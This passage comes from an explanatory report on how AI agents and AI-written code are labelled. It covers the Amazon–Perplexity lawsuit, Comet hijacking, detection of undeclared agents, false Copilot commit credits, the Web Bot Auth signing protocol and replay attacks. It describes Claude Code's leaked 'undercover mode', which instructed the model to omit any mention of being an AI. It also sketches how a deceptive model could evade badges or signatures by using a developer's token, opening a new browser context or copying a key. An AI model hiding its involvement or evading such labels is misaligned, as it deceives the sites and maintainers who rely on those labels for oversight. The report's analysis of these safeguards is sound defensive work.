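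Kaba's letter also raises security concerns, citing reports from 2025 that attackers could hijack Comet's agent. In one reported attack, called CometJacking, a single click was enough to make the agent steal data. A hijacked agent still has the customer's valid login, so Amazon gets no warning. If a label showed Amazon which sessions an agent was running, Amazon could ask customers to confirm unusual orders in only those sessions. Without a label, it has to ask all customers for confirmation or none. Amazon also says it has spent money tracing Comet's visits, and tracing them again after each evasion.

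Both companies have good arguments, but for less than they want. Amazon's security concerns justify asking agents to identify themselves, but are a much weaker reason to exclude every agent that does. Perplexity's argument supports letting customers use an agent, though it doesn't clearly support letting them hide it from the shop. A rule that required disclosure and stopped shops from turning agents away merely for being agents would give each company most of what its argument supports. Neither company can establish such a rule alone, and the lawsuit was never likely to, because anti-hacking law concerns who entered a computer and whether they had permission.

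### What the courts decided

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case goes on. She found that Amazon was likely to show that the Assistant entered customers' accounts without authorisation, because Amazon had refused it access and the customers' consent could not override that refusal. The order barred Perplexity's agents from those accounts and told Perplexity to delete the Amazon customer data they had collected. The order never took effect. Perplexity appealed on 10 March, and the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold on 17 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

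On 4 August a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. The CFAA applies to anyone who intentionally "accesses" a protected computer without authorisation, and the panel interpreted access as entering the computer system itself. It then looked at how the Assistant works, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes. The customer's browser fetches a page from Amazon. The Assistant takes a screenshot of it and sends the screenshot from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers. Those servers send back an instruction, such as which button to press, and the Assistant carries it out in the browser. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.

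The panel concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, had entered Amazon's computers. It ruled out the Assistant because the statute is about persons and the Assistant is a tool, "however advanced". The panel distinguished an earlier case that Amazon relied on, in which the company Power Ventures had caused messages to be sent on Facebook from its own systems. It also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, because Amazon's reading might have exposed ordinary customers to prosecution for using an agent. Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the panel. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* reports that the judges found the claims about worse prices and products weak and abstract.

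The decision does not settle whether an agent has to say what it is. The Assistant's silence would have mattered mainly to the question of authorisation, and ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the panel never reached that question, because without access there was nothing to authorise. The panel found only, on an early record, that Amazon would probably lose under two particular statutes, so the decision does not establish a right to browse undeclared. The panel left open claims in contract and tort, and whether a company with more control over its agent, or one whose servers contacted the shop directly, might count as entering the shop's computers.

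This last reservation means that agents with identical labels could create different legal risks for their makers. Suppose two agents sent Amazon identical strings and bought identical goods, one from the customer's laptop and the other from its maker's data centre. Only the maker of the second would face a serious risk under the CFAA, although both visits would be equally opaque to Amazon.

A footnote in the opinion preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service for users. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but warns that Perplexity may still face other claims. In comments on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the decision means for Perplexity's customers. Those customers agreed to Amazon's terms, so they may be the ones who break them when an undeclared agent shops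 in their name. Yet they do not write the User-Agent header, and most probably do not know it exists.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on 18 August to reconsider the ruling, according to Yona, a legal writer at FindLaw. It argued that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for agents entering their secure systems, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court denied the request on 10 September.

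In an amended complaint of 21 September, Amazon relied on contract law instead of hacking law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon also accused Perplexity of having told the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The August decision depended heavily on how Comet works, so a correction to that description could reopen the question of access. No ruling on the new complaint had been reported as of early December 2026.

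The day before it filed, Amazon began blocking another agent, Meta's new assistant Muse. Bishop (2026) broke the story in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and Meta had declined. One of Amazon's complaints was again that the agent does not identify itself while browsing. Manic (2026) explains in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that Amazon fell back on its conditions of use because robots.txt can only address a program by name, and Muse supplied none.

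### How common undeclared agents are

Comet and Muse are not unusual. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 deployed agents, found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Only one agent signed its requests. These figures are from the end of 2025 and are based on documentation, so some of the 21 may disclose in ways their makers haven't documented. Even so, a shop cannot rely on an undocumented label, because it does not know what to look for.

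Counting hidden visits directly is harder, since they look like visits from Chrome in a server's log. Canary tokens, which are made-up words or numbers that appear nowhere else on the web, can reveal some of them. The site's owner puts a different token in the page for each visitor and later asks a chatbot about that page. If the answer contains one of the tokens, the log shows which visit supplied it and what name that visitor gave. Researchers used canary tokens in a May 2026 study of scrapers, the page-collecting programs that supply chatbots with text. The method depends on the chatbot repeating what it read, so it would not reveal an agent that fills a basket and leaves without repeating any of the page's text.

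### Guessing from behaviour

A shop has to infer the presence of such an agent from other traces. The visitor's network address helps identify programs that run in data centres, because those addresses belong to hosting companies. It helps little with Comet, whose requests come from the customer's computer, as the customer's own visits do.

Behaviour may reveal more about whether a visitor is a person or software. People tend to move the pointer in wavering curves, type at an uneven pace and scroll back to reread. Software can put the pointer straight on a button and fill in a whole address at once. An agent like the Assistant also has to send a screenshot and wait for instructions, which presumably makes the timing of its actions recognisable.

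Behavioural fingerprinting means identifying a visitor from patterns of this kind. FP-Agent, a research system that uses it, detected all seven browsing agents in its developers' test. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, detected one of the seven. The gap suggests that today's agents do little to imitate human behaviour. But seven is a small sample, and a method that worked on only two-thirds of all browsing agents would still have about a 6% chance of detecting all seven in a random sample. A company that sells filtering also has a strong reason to be cautious, because its clients lose a sale every time it blocks a real customer.

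Even a good detector cannot prove that a visitor is an agent. If agents make 2% of the visits to a shop, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of human visits, then out of 10,000 visits it would flag 190 by agents and 98 by people. About a third of the flagged visitors would be human. People who navigate by keyboard or voice may be over-represented among them, because their visits also lack the usual pointer movements. In a browser like Comet, a visit may not be wholly human or wholly automated, because a customer can browse for ten minutes and then let the Assistant check out.

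A behavioural fingerprint also goes out of date with the next version of the software, whereas a signature stays reliable until someone steals the key or breaks the cryptography. Developers can change the pattern on purpose, by adding random pauses and curved pointer movements, or by accident, when they make the agent faster. Amazon's barrier of August 2025 worked for less than a day.

Detection is more useful for giving an agent's maker a reason to declare it. If a shop refuses every declared agent, the maker does better by hiding the agent unless the shop catches every hidden one or the penalties are heavy. If the shop instead serves declared agents and blocks only those it catches hiding, the maker gains little from hiding, and even a mediocre detector can make declaring the better choice.

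## AI credits on code commits, written by tools or set by servers

Labels on code have to last longer than labels on shopping agents, which a shop mostly needs only while the agent is shopping. A programmer who finds a flaw may want to know who or what wrote a line of code five years earlier. Most programmers keep that history in Git, a system for recording changes to code. AI tools usually credit themselves there in a line of plain text. GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, also marks work that arrives from a program's account, and the program does not control that mark.

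### Commits and trailers

Suppose the mill's web developer changes the order form so that it rejects orders above a customer's limit. The developer saves the change as a commit, which consists of a snapshot of the code, the hash of the previous commit, the author's name and email address, the date, and a message such as this one:

```
Reject orders above the customer's limit

Co-authored-by: Copilot <copilot@github.com>
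```

The last line is a trailer, which is a name and a value at the end of the message. Programmers used "Co-authored-by" to share credit with colleagues before AI tools began using it. Copilot is the brand name of the AI coding tools from GitHub and its owner, Microsoft. Any person or program that can write the message can add the line, put another tool's name in it or leave it out. GitHub shows the co-author beside the author without asking the co-author to confirm the credit.

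A trailer is much harder to change once others have copied the commit. Git identifies each commit by a hash that covers its message and the previous commit's hash, so deleting the trailer changes the hash of that commit and every later one. Everyone with a copy then has to switch to the new history. This protects both true and false trailers from being changed unnoticed. If the developer signs the commit, the signature also covers the trailer, even if it is false.

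### Visual Studio Code credits Copilot for human work

In 2026 Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, added many such false lines. The setting that controls whether the editor credits Copilot on commits was off by default until Microsoft changed it. According to heise online's *WTF*, the change was meant to credit Copilot whenever it had contributed, even if it had only completed a line as the developer typed. heise tested version 1.118 and found that the default covered only Copilot's chat and agent.

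VS Code also credited Copilot on commits made without AI, including those of developers who had switched the AI features off, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft caught sneaking "Co-Authored-by Copilot" into VS Code commits*. The credit line did not appear in the window where developers write the commit message. Some developers noticed it later and tried to delete it by hand, heise reported, but it reappeared after they published the commit.

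Dmitriy Vasyura, the Microsoft developer behind the change, acknowledged both errors and said version 1.119 would restore the old default. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* confirms that the setting is off by default again. Vasyura denied any ill intent. He said some customers expect an editor to label AI-generated code and that many similar tools do so. Many users suspected that Microsoft wanted to inflate Copilot's usage figures.

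One developer quoted by Windows Central worried about appearing to use an AI tool that their company had not approved. Chan and colleagues had warned that innocent people may be unable to rebut a false ID, and a developer wrongly accused in this case would have to prove that they had not used a tool built into their own editor. Corrections were also laborious. On the code server of 3GPP, which sets mobile phone standards, someone filed a request titled *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code* to replace the message on a single commit.

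No attacker was involved, and, as with TRUSTe's seals, better cryptography would not have helped, because the editor itself issued the false credits.

### Claude Code's undercover mode

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally adds a line to its commits that credits Claude. On 30 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published a file with version 2.1.88 that let outsiders reconstruct the program's more than 512,000 lines of source code, according to *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Readers of the code soon found an "undercover mode" that instructed the model to leave out the credit.

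Claude Code's Undercover Mode is for Anthropic staff working on public code. AkitaOnRails' *claude code source code leaked what we found inside* (2026), a developer's reading of the source, describes its purpose as preventing accidental leaks of internal information. When the mode is on, Claude Code adds instructions to the model's system prompt. WaveSpeed's *Claude Code Undercover Mode* lists what the model must leave out, including model code names, the version numbers of unreleased models, and the names of internal projects and chat channels. The model must also omit the phrase "Claude Code", any mention that it is an AI, and all co-author lines.

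Those last items caused the argument. According to Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak*, critics pointed to an instruction to write commit messages as a human developer would. In a forum thread started by d4rkp4ttern, defenders replied that the mode concerned company secrets, and that any customer can turn off the credit in Claude Code's settings anyway. Both points are true, but protecting secrets does not require hiding the AI's involvement, since a line reading "written with an AI tool" would not reveal a code name. *Inside Claude Code* suggests that Anthropic may want to test unannounced models in public without disclosing it. That would explain why staff might leave out the model's name, and perhaps the company's, but it would hardly explain why they should hide that an AI was involved.

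Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". That statement does not explain the mode, and the company is not known to have explained it publicly. Nobody can tell from the source code how often staff used the mode or how many unlabelled commits resulted. Outsiders can't count those commits because they look like any others by the same people.

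Some ordinary users remove or replace the credit. One participant in the thread works for a company that replaces the credit with its own. Another tells the model never to add the line and runs a script that deletes it in case the model does so anyway. In all these cases, the software or its owner decided the label, so a more honest model would have made little difference.

### The Linux kernel tries a declaration rule

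The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, asked people to declare AI help but stopped asking within a year. Contributors send proposed changes, called patches, mostly by email, and maintainers decide which to accept. From version 7.0 on, the kernel's rules in *AI Coding Assistants* called for a trailer beginning "Assisted-by", with the tool's name and the model's version. The stated purpose was to track AI's changing role in development.

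The same document forbids AI agents to add the kernel's "Signed-off-by" trailer, which is separate from the one about the tool and records who is responsible for the code. A contributor adds it to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code. Only a human can legally do this, and that person must review any AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

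It was never clear how much AI help developers should declare. LWN, a news site that covers the Linux kernel, reported a debate in 2025 over whether code completion should count. Steven Rostedt, a maintainer, suggested that developers disclose whenever an AI had created an algorithm.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, made the best argument for the tag, which was quoted in a July 2026 reply on the kernel mailing list. He wanted to know when someone had used AI so he could review the patch accordingly, and did not care which model it was. A contributor who lied when asked would be to blame for the lie. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, had already pointed out in January that any such rule is limited because the people who send in careless AI-generated patches don't label them.

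Honest contributors also had reasons not to declare their use of AI tools. Under the kernel's guidance, maintainers could demand extra testing of a tool-assisted patch, review it later than others or reject it without a detailed review, according to The Next Web's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked*. Some people also feared a backlash, and others had never read the rule. Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, reports that at least one maintainer deleted the tags before accepting patches.

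Corbet was circulating a proposal by another maintainer, Christian Brauner, to shorten the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM" (for large language model). Brauner objected that naming models gave their makers free advertising. Theodore Ts'o, quoted by Carvalho Chehab (2026) on the mailing list, added that some developers use unreleased products whose names are not public. Anthropic's staff had the same problem, and the short tag would have let them disclose that they used AI without naming the product.

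By then maintainers could learn very little from the tag. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) gives LWN's count for version 7.3, in which 1,884 of 18,533 changes, or about 10%, carried it. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed that around 90% of contributors used language models. If 90% of changes also involved AI, the formula for unlabelled flour orders gives an 89% chance that an untagged change did, almost the same as for any change. If the share were only 30%, the chance for an untagged change would still be 22%. The presence of a tag was only somewhat more informative. Hildenbrand (2026), another maintainer, complained that it did not show how the contributor had used the model, which might have designed the whole change or only tidied its description.

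On 8 October 2026, about 30 leading developers meeting in Prague agreed to drop the requirement. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Kroah-Hartman had come to agree with the idea. When one developer argued that the kernel still needed a way to set expectations about AI, Torvalds sarcastically proposed banning compilers too, to make the point that what matters is whether contributors understand their code. The current online version of *AI Coding Assistants* no longer has a section on attribution but keeps the sign-off rule.

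Maintainers still want to know how people make patches. A separate kernel document still includes a request that contributors disclose generated content, and attendees at the Prague meeting suggested doing so in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Disclosure there helps reviewers but is less useful to someone tracing a fault years later, because Git does not normally store cover letters with the code.

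LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, makes this complaint and adds a legal one. The US Copyright Office expects people who register a partly AI-generated work to identify the human-made parts, and the post argues that a kernel without such records therefore could not enforce its licence. This seems overstated as an objection to dropping the tag, because the tag never identified the lines a model had written and was missing from nine in ten changes. Such a patchy record could mislead even when used to trace faults, since anyone comparing error rates would count mistakes in undeclared AI code as human ones.

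Two other operating systems have stricter rules. Gentoo bans AI-generated contributions, and NetBSD requires prior approval for them. Both still depend on contributors to admit what they used. The "Not-assisted-by" tag that the kernel developer Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly proposed in Prague would too.

### Badges set by the platform

GitHub can label some work without asking anyone, because it knows which account sent it. A program that works on GitHub under its own name is called a GitHub App, and its label comes about in five steps:

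1. The app's developer registers it. GitHub creates a bot account for it, with a name ending in "[bot]", and the developer obtains a secret key for the app.
2. The owner of a repository, which is a project's store of code, installs the app and chooses what it may do there.
3. When the app wants to act, it signs a short request with its key. GitHub checks the signature and returns a token that works for an hour.
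4. The app sends the token with each action, such as opening a pull request, which is a proposal to add code to a repository.
5. GitHub looks up whose token it is, records the bot account as the author and shows a "bot" badge beside the name.

The app doesn't send the badge itself, so it can't leave it out. If the app also creates its commits through GitHub's API and leaves the author fields blank, GitHub fills in the bot's name, signs the commit with GitHub's own key and marks it "Verified".

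GitHub's Copilot coding agent shows how such a label can be useful. A developer assigns it a task, and it works on GitHub's servers and opens a pull request under its own name. Its commits list Copilot as the author and the developer as co-author, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Because GitHub knows who assigned the task, it can stop that person from approving the result where a project requires someone else's review. However, GitHub both runs this agent and vouches for its label. It has less reason to misstate the label when another company's agent works through a GitHub App.

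Discord, a messaging platform, handles bots in much the same way. A developer registers a bot and receives a token for it, and Discord puts an "APP" tag on every message sent with that token. The bot can change its name and picture but not the tag. People can also run a program through an ordinary user account, which gets no tag. Discord forbids this and may close the account if it detects the program.

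### What the badge survives

If a deceptive model runs the mill's coding agent through a GitHub App, it can claim in its pull request description that a person typed the code, but the bot badge will still appear above that claim. The undercover instructions would fail here for the same reason. They can work on a programmer's own computer because Claude Code normally sends its commits with the programmer's credentials.

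The badge identifies an account but doesn't show who or what wrote the content. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating the outside code that a project relies on, had a bot badge long before it had anything to do with language models. An employee could also write text by hand and send it through a company's bot. Anyone who steals the app's key can post as the bot until the owner cancels the key.

Authorship is easier to fake on the commits inside a pull request than on the pull request itself. Git lets anyone enter any author name and email address, and GitHub uses the address to decide whose name and picture to show. Someone with permission to add code can therefore make a commit appear to be Dependabot's without its key. Attackers did this in 2023, using stolen access tokens to plant malicious code in hundreds of repositories, according to the security firm Checkmarx. The "Verified" mark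 could distinguish Dependabot's real commits from these fakes, because a false name and address do not produce GitHub's signature.

Missing badges are far more common, and most involve no deceit. If the mill's developer lets an agent use a personal token, GitHub attributes everything the agent does to the developer. GitHub can show an app's icon beside the user's picture when the app acts for the user with a token GitHub issued for that purpose, but not when an agent uses the developer's personal token. A model with a bot account could also avoid its badge by using the developer's personal token if it found it on the same machine. The mill can prevent that by running the agent on a separate machine that holds only the app's key.

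That precaution does nothing about code that the developer pastes into the editor from a chatbot. GitHub checks every change that enters its repositories and correctly records that the developer sent the code, but it can't check who wrote the code, because the writing happened elsewhere. Build provenance, which ties a finished software package to the code and the system that built it, also starts too late to show who wrote that code. To find out about pasted code, the mill has to ask the developer, as the kernel's maintainers still do.

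## Web Bot Auth and signed requests from web agents

GitHub can badge an app's work because the app's developer registered with GitHub. An agent that browses the web may visit hundreds of sites in a day, and its operator can't register with each of them. Web Bot Auth is a draft protocol that lets an agent sign its requests so that any site can check the signature, even on the agent's first visit. It uses HTTP Message Signatures, a general IETF standard for signing parts of a web request.

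*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version and explains why older ways of recognising an agent are not enough. Anyone can copy a User-Agent string. A cloud platform's IP address belongs to the platform, so it reveals little about which customer is using it. An operator could agree on a password with every site, but that is impractical beyond a few partners, and each new partner is another place where the password can leak.

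Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. Meunier (2025) announced the first drafts in May 2025. The IETF set up a working group that October and expected it to submit a standard for approval by 30 April 2026, according to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page. The group missed that date. According to the IETF's history of *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), the group adopted the current draft only on 1 September 2026, so details may still change.

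### From published key to checked request

Suppose the bakery's agent looks up flour prices on the mill's website on Monday morning, and its operator owns the domain operator.example. The protocol then works as follows:

1. In advance, the operator generates a key pair and publishes the public key in a file called a key directory. The file sits at a standard address on the operator's domain.
2. The agent's software chooses which parts of the request to sign. It writes their names and values into a short text, called the signature base, and signs that text with the secret key.
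3. The software sends the request with three extra headers.
4. The mill's server reads the operator's URL from one of those headers and fetches the key directory, unless it already has a recent copy.
5. The server picks the right key, rebuilds the signature base from the request it received, and checks the signature against it.

A request that the agent signed at 9:00 (UTC) on Monday 30 November 2026 might look like this, with the long values shortened and one header spread over several lines:

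```
GET /prices HTTP/1.1
Host: mill.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://operator.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
                 created=1796029200;
                 expires=1796115600;
                 keyid="poqkLG...";
                 tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:jdq0Sq...:
```

The first two lines would be there without Web Bot Auth. The name `sig1` only ties the three new headers together, since a request can carry more than one signature.

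| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| `Signature-Agent` | Gives the URL at which the operator publishes its keys |
| `"@authority"` | Includes the site's name, mill.example, in the signed text |
| `"signature-agent";key="sig1"` | Includes the operator's URL in the signed text, so that nobody can swap it for another |
| `created`, `expires` | Limit the signature's life, in seconds since the start of 1970; here they are 24 hours apart, the longest the draft recommends |
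| `keyid` | Is a hash of the public key, with which the server finds the right key in the directory |
| `tag` | Marks the signature as one for Web Bot Auth rather than some other use of the same standard |
| `Signature` | Is the signature itself |

The signed text here consists of the site's name, the operator's URL and the settings in `Signature-Input`. It doesn't include `/prices`.

### What the mill can conclude

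If the check succeeds, the mill knows that someone who holds a key published at operator.example signed that text. Meunier and Major add that a valid signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. A fraudster can register a respectable-looking domain, publish a key there and produce valid signatures. The draft leaves questions of delegated authority, such as whether the bakery's owner wanted the agent to place an order, to other protocols.

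The mill can still reliably recognise the same party again. Because the identifier is the URL, not the key, the operator can replace its keys without losing its reputation. The mill can record, limit or block the URL, as it now does with network addresses. After a year of paid invoices, the mill may only want to know that it is dealing with the same operator as before.

One URL can identify an agent that many people use. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* classes that agent's access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control what it does. OpenAI's signature therefore doesn't distinguish a careful customer from a malicious one. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a format in which operators can publish more about themselves. The card gives an agent's identity, purpose and expected request rate, but the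 operator writes it, so it is another self-declaration, much like the Agent Cards in Google's A2A protocol.

The mill also has to store keys correctly. According to minutes from the IETF (2025), Jonathan Hoyland warned the working group that anyone can host anyone else's public key at their own URL. In a related attack, a fraudster publishes a key at fraud.example and visits the mill once, so that the mill stores the key. The fraudster then signs a second request with the same key but gives operator.example as the URL. If the mill searches its stored keys by `keyid` alone, it attributes the request to operator.example, the bakery's operator. The operator can't detect this, because the mill never fetches the operator's directory. To prevent this, Meunier and Major's draft requires sites to look up the URL and the key together.

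### Replaying a signed request

Suppose someone copies the three headers from the agent's request for prices. Encryption hides them in transit, but a company that filters traffic to the mill's server can read them, and the server may log them. At three in the afternoon, the thief sends the mill a new request with the same headers. This one is a POST, the type of request that submits a form, and it goes to `/orders`, which needs no login. Its body asks for 2,000 kilograms of rye in the bakery's name.

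The mill's server rebuilds the signature base. The site's name and the operator's URL are the same as in the morning, and the signature has not expired. The type of request, the page and the order were never in the signed text, so the signature is still valid after the thief changes them. The mill now has what looks like a signed order from the bakery's agent. The thief can send any number of different orders until nine on Tuesday morning. They can't use the headers at another mill, because the site's name would be different.

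The agent could have prevented most of this by signing more of its request. Each row of the table adds a component to the ones above it.

| Component added | What it stops | What a thief can still do |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the site's name and operator's URL | Use on other sites | Send the mill any request at all |
| `@method`, the type of request | Turning a request to read into an order | Read other pages as the agent |
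| `@path`, the page | Use on other pages | Change the search terms in the address, or the body of an order |
| `@target-uri`, the full address | Changing the search terms | Change the body of an order |
| `Content-Digest`, a header with a hash of the body | Changing the order | Send the identical order again |

The draft recommends narrowing signatures in this way, but a signature that covers only the site's name still conforms. The draft doesn't require signatures to cover a hash of the request body, because most automated visits only read pages, and software would have to hold a whole upload in memory to hash it before sending. That is sensible for a program that indexes the web but a poor default for an agent that buys things, since anyone who intercepted a signed order for 200 kilograms could change it to 2,000 and the signature would still be valid.

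To stop a thief from resending an exact copy of a signed order, the mill needs a nonce, a number used only once. The mill can reject an unsigned or badly signed request and ask for a new signature that includes a nonce. It then has to keep a list of the nonces it has seen. If it runs several servers, they must share one list, or two of them could accept the same order at the same moment.

OpenAI's signatures exceed the Web Bot Auth minimum. In August 2025, Willison sent ChatGPT agent to a test page and logged its request (*ChatGPT agent’s user-agent*, 2025). The signature covered the site's name, the type of request, the page and OpenAI's URL. It included a nonce and expired after an hour. Its `keyid` matched a key that Castle, a security company, had found in OpenAI's directory. Someone who copied the headers before the signature expired could only have fetched the same test page again,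 perhaps with different search terms.

### Where the signing key sits

The draft requires only that the signing key be available when the agent makes a request. Operators can therefore keep the key in the agent's own process, where the browser or script signs each request, or in an outgoing proxy, a separate server that adds signatures to all the agent's traffic. The proxy is more intrusive because it has to decrypt each request to add the headers, then encrypt it again for the site. The agent's machine must trust the proxy's certificate, and the proxy can read all the traffic, including passwords.

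Keeping the signing key in a proxy takes extra work, but it helps against a deceptive model. A model that can run commands where the key is stored may be able to copy it, or can write a short script that sends unsigned requests. A model behind a proxy can do neither if the proxy has complete mediation, meaning that every other route out of the network is blocked.

The browser for agents that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents to developers falls somewhere between these designs. It runs on AWS's servers, but its signing depends on an extension that works only in the browser's default context. AWS's *Troubleshoot AgentCore Browser* explains that Web Bot Auth isn't available in any new context, roughly a separate private session, that a developer's automation code opens. AWS treats this as a technical problem and advises developers not to open new contexts. But some agents write their own automation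 code, so a model could presumably open a new context to avoid the label. Customers can avoid it more easily, because they choose whether to turn signing on, as AWS's *BrowserSigningConfigInput* shows.

An outside attacker who takes over the agent's software also gains more if the software holds the key. The attacker can steal the key and sign any request from any machine, so making signatures cover more components of a request no longer helps. The protocol has no way to revoke a key immediately. The operator can remove the key from its directory, but each site may keep accepting it until the site's stored copy of the directory expires, which takes a day in the draft's example. If the key is in a proxy, the attacker can get requests signed only while connected to the proxy. Disconnecting the hijacked machine stops further signing immediately, but the attacker may still use signatures already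 collected.

Like the mail server, neither design restrains an operator who wants to mislead. The operator could even rent out its reputation to other people's agents. The operator would have less freedom if another company ran the signing component. Meunier and Major describe an agent that signs a request and a remote browser company that then adds its own signature, which covers the agent's. This gives the site evidence from a separate party that a request with the agent's signature passed through that browser. The two signatures do not show that the agent authorised the browser to act for it, and an operator who dislikes the arrangement can use a different browser.

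### Adoption and unsigned visits

Several large web companies have begun to sign or check requests. Cloudflare announced support for Web Bot Auth in May 2025, and the security firm DataDome dates OpenAI's first signatures to 25 July. OpenAI still signs requests from ChatGPT's cloud browser, and its guide *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains how to allow these requests through Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel, which filter or host traffic for other sites.

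AWS added request signing to its agent browser as a preview in October 2025. According to AWS (2025), its firewall began checking signatures and automatically letting verified agents through on 21 November.

According to its *Changelog*, Google introduced Google-Agent, its name for agents that browse on a user's behalf, on 20 March 2026 and added instructions for checking signatures on 4 May. The instructions, *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, say that Google signs only some of Google-Agent's requests and that sites should keep checking network addresses as well.

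All these companies want sites to recognise their agents. Meunier and Major write that the protocol is for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". An operator with a bad reputation can abandon its URL and set up another, or leave its requests unsigned. They conclude that a site receiving an unsigned request "has learned nothing about the sender", not even whether it is a person.

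That is close to true today, though it would be too strong if nearly every agent signed its requests. If agents made 30% of visits and one agent in thirty signed, the share in the AI Agent Index, an unsigned visit would have a 29% chance of coming from an agent.

If an operator signs all its requests, an unsigned request in its name is fake. Sites can't yet apply this test to Google-Agent, since many of its genuine requests are unsigned. The test doesn't help much with ChatGPT either. The agent Willison logged had the User-Agent string of ordinary Chrome on a Mac, although another header indicated Linux. Without its three signature headers, the visit would have looked much like a person's.

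### Gatekeepers and tracking

The IETF working group's minutes from November 2025 record that Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell pushed back on the idea and asked the group to define the problem first. The following July, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) described in *Anonymous Bot Authentication* what could go wrong if every bot had to identify itself. Government sites could block bots that track law enforcement, housing sites could block bots that look for discrimination, and shops could block bots that compare prices. People would also no longer be able to use automated tools anonymously.

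Another risk is that a few intermediaries will decide which agents can use much of the web. Almost anyone can sign requests, but somebody has to decide which URLs deserve trust. A business such as a mill can't research thousands of them and will probably leave the decision to its firewall provider. AWS explains in *Reduce CAPTCHAs for AI agents browsing the web with Web Bot Auth* (2025) that it automatically registers its customers' agents with Akamai, Cloudflare and HUMAN, and that a growing number of sites behind those firewalls let verified bots in by default. A start-up that signs its requests correctly but isn't registered with any of these providers may still meet a CAPTCHA.

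Publishers can also use the same system to set prices. According to AWS (2026), publishers that use its firewall have been able to charge unverified agents a different price from verified search crawlers since June 2026. AWS and Cloudflare both offer browsers for agents as well as firewalls that screen agents. Their employees are also writing the rules, since everyone who wrote the proposed agent card works for Cloudflare or Amazon.

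Supporters can answer that nobody needs permission to take part. Anyone with a domain can publish a key, whereas a small operator that wanted a recognisable network address previously had to buy a block of them. Sites can also verify signatures themselves. Engineers at the ticket seller SeatGeek wrote their own code to verify ChatGPT's, though they used Cloudflare's open-source version to find several small errors. Meunier and Major also state that the draft gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently.

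These answers show that the protocol can work without gatekeepers, but not that it will. The draft deliberately doesn't define how an operator earns trust, so the firewall companies have defined it themselves. A sentence in a technical standard is also unlikely to stop a shop from blocking unsigned visitors if that suits its business.

Signatures help sites track people more when fewer people share a URL. A site that receives a signed visit from ChatGPT learns only that one of ChatGPT's many users sent it. If the bakery ran its own agent under its own domain, every mill could recognise the bakery and see which prices it checked. Meunier and Major advise operators to use keys that stand for a company or a role, not a person, and to replace them regularly. However, replacing keys does little to prevent tracking, because the design depends on the URL staying the same.

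They also answer that anyone who doesn't want their agent identified should not use the protocol. That is fair as long as sites still accept unsigned requests on reasonable terms.

Separate keys for each customer would improve accountability but reduce privacy. AWS planned to introduce them once the protocol was final. A site could then block a single customer whose agent misbehaved, instead of blocking or admitting all customers, but it could also track every well-behaved customer across visits.

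### Anonymous credentials

Rescorla and Barnes propose a way to limit what agents do without learning whose they are. An anonymous credential lets its holder prove membership of a group without revealing which member it is. In their design, an agent gets and uses one in four steps:

1. The operator registers with an organisation called an Anchor, which checks it against a published policy. For example, the Anchor might require a registered company or a payment of $100. It then signs an Endorsement for the agent.
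2. When the agent first visits a site, it proves that it has a valid Endorsement from that Anchor. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The checker, called a Moderator, may be the site itself or a company working with it.
3. The proof includes a number tied to the Moderator's domain and the current time window. If the agent tries to use the same Endorsement there again within that window, the same number appears, and the Moderator refuses.
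4. The Moderator issues a Credential that is good for a limited number of uses, and the agent presents it on later visits.

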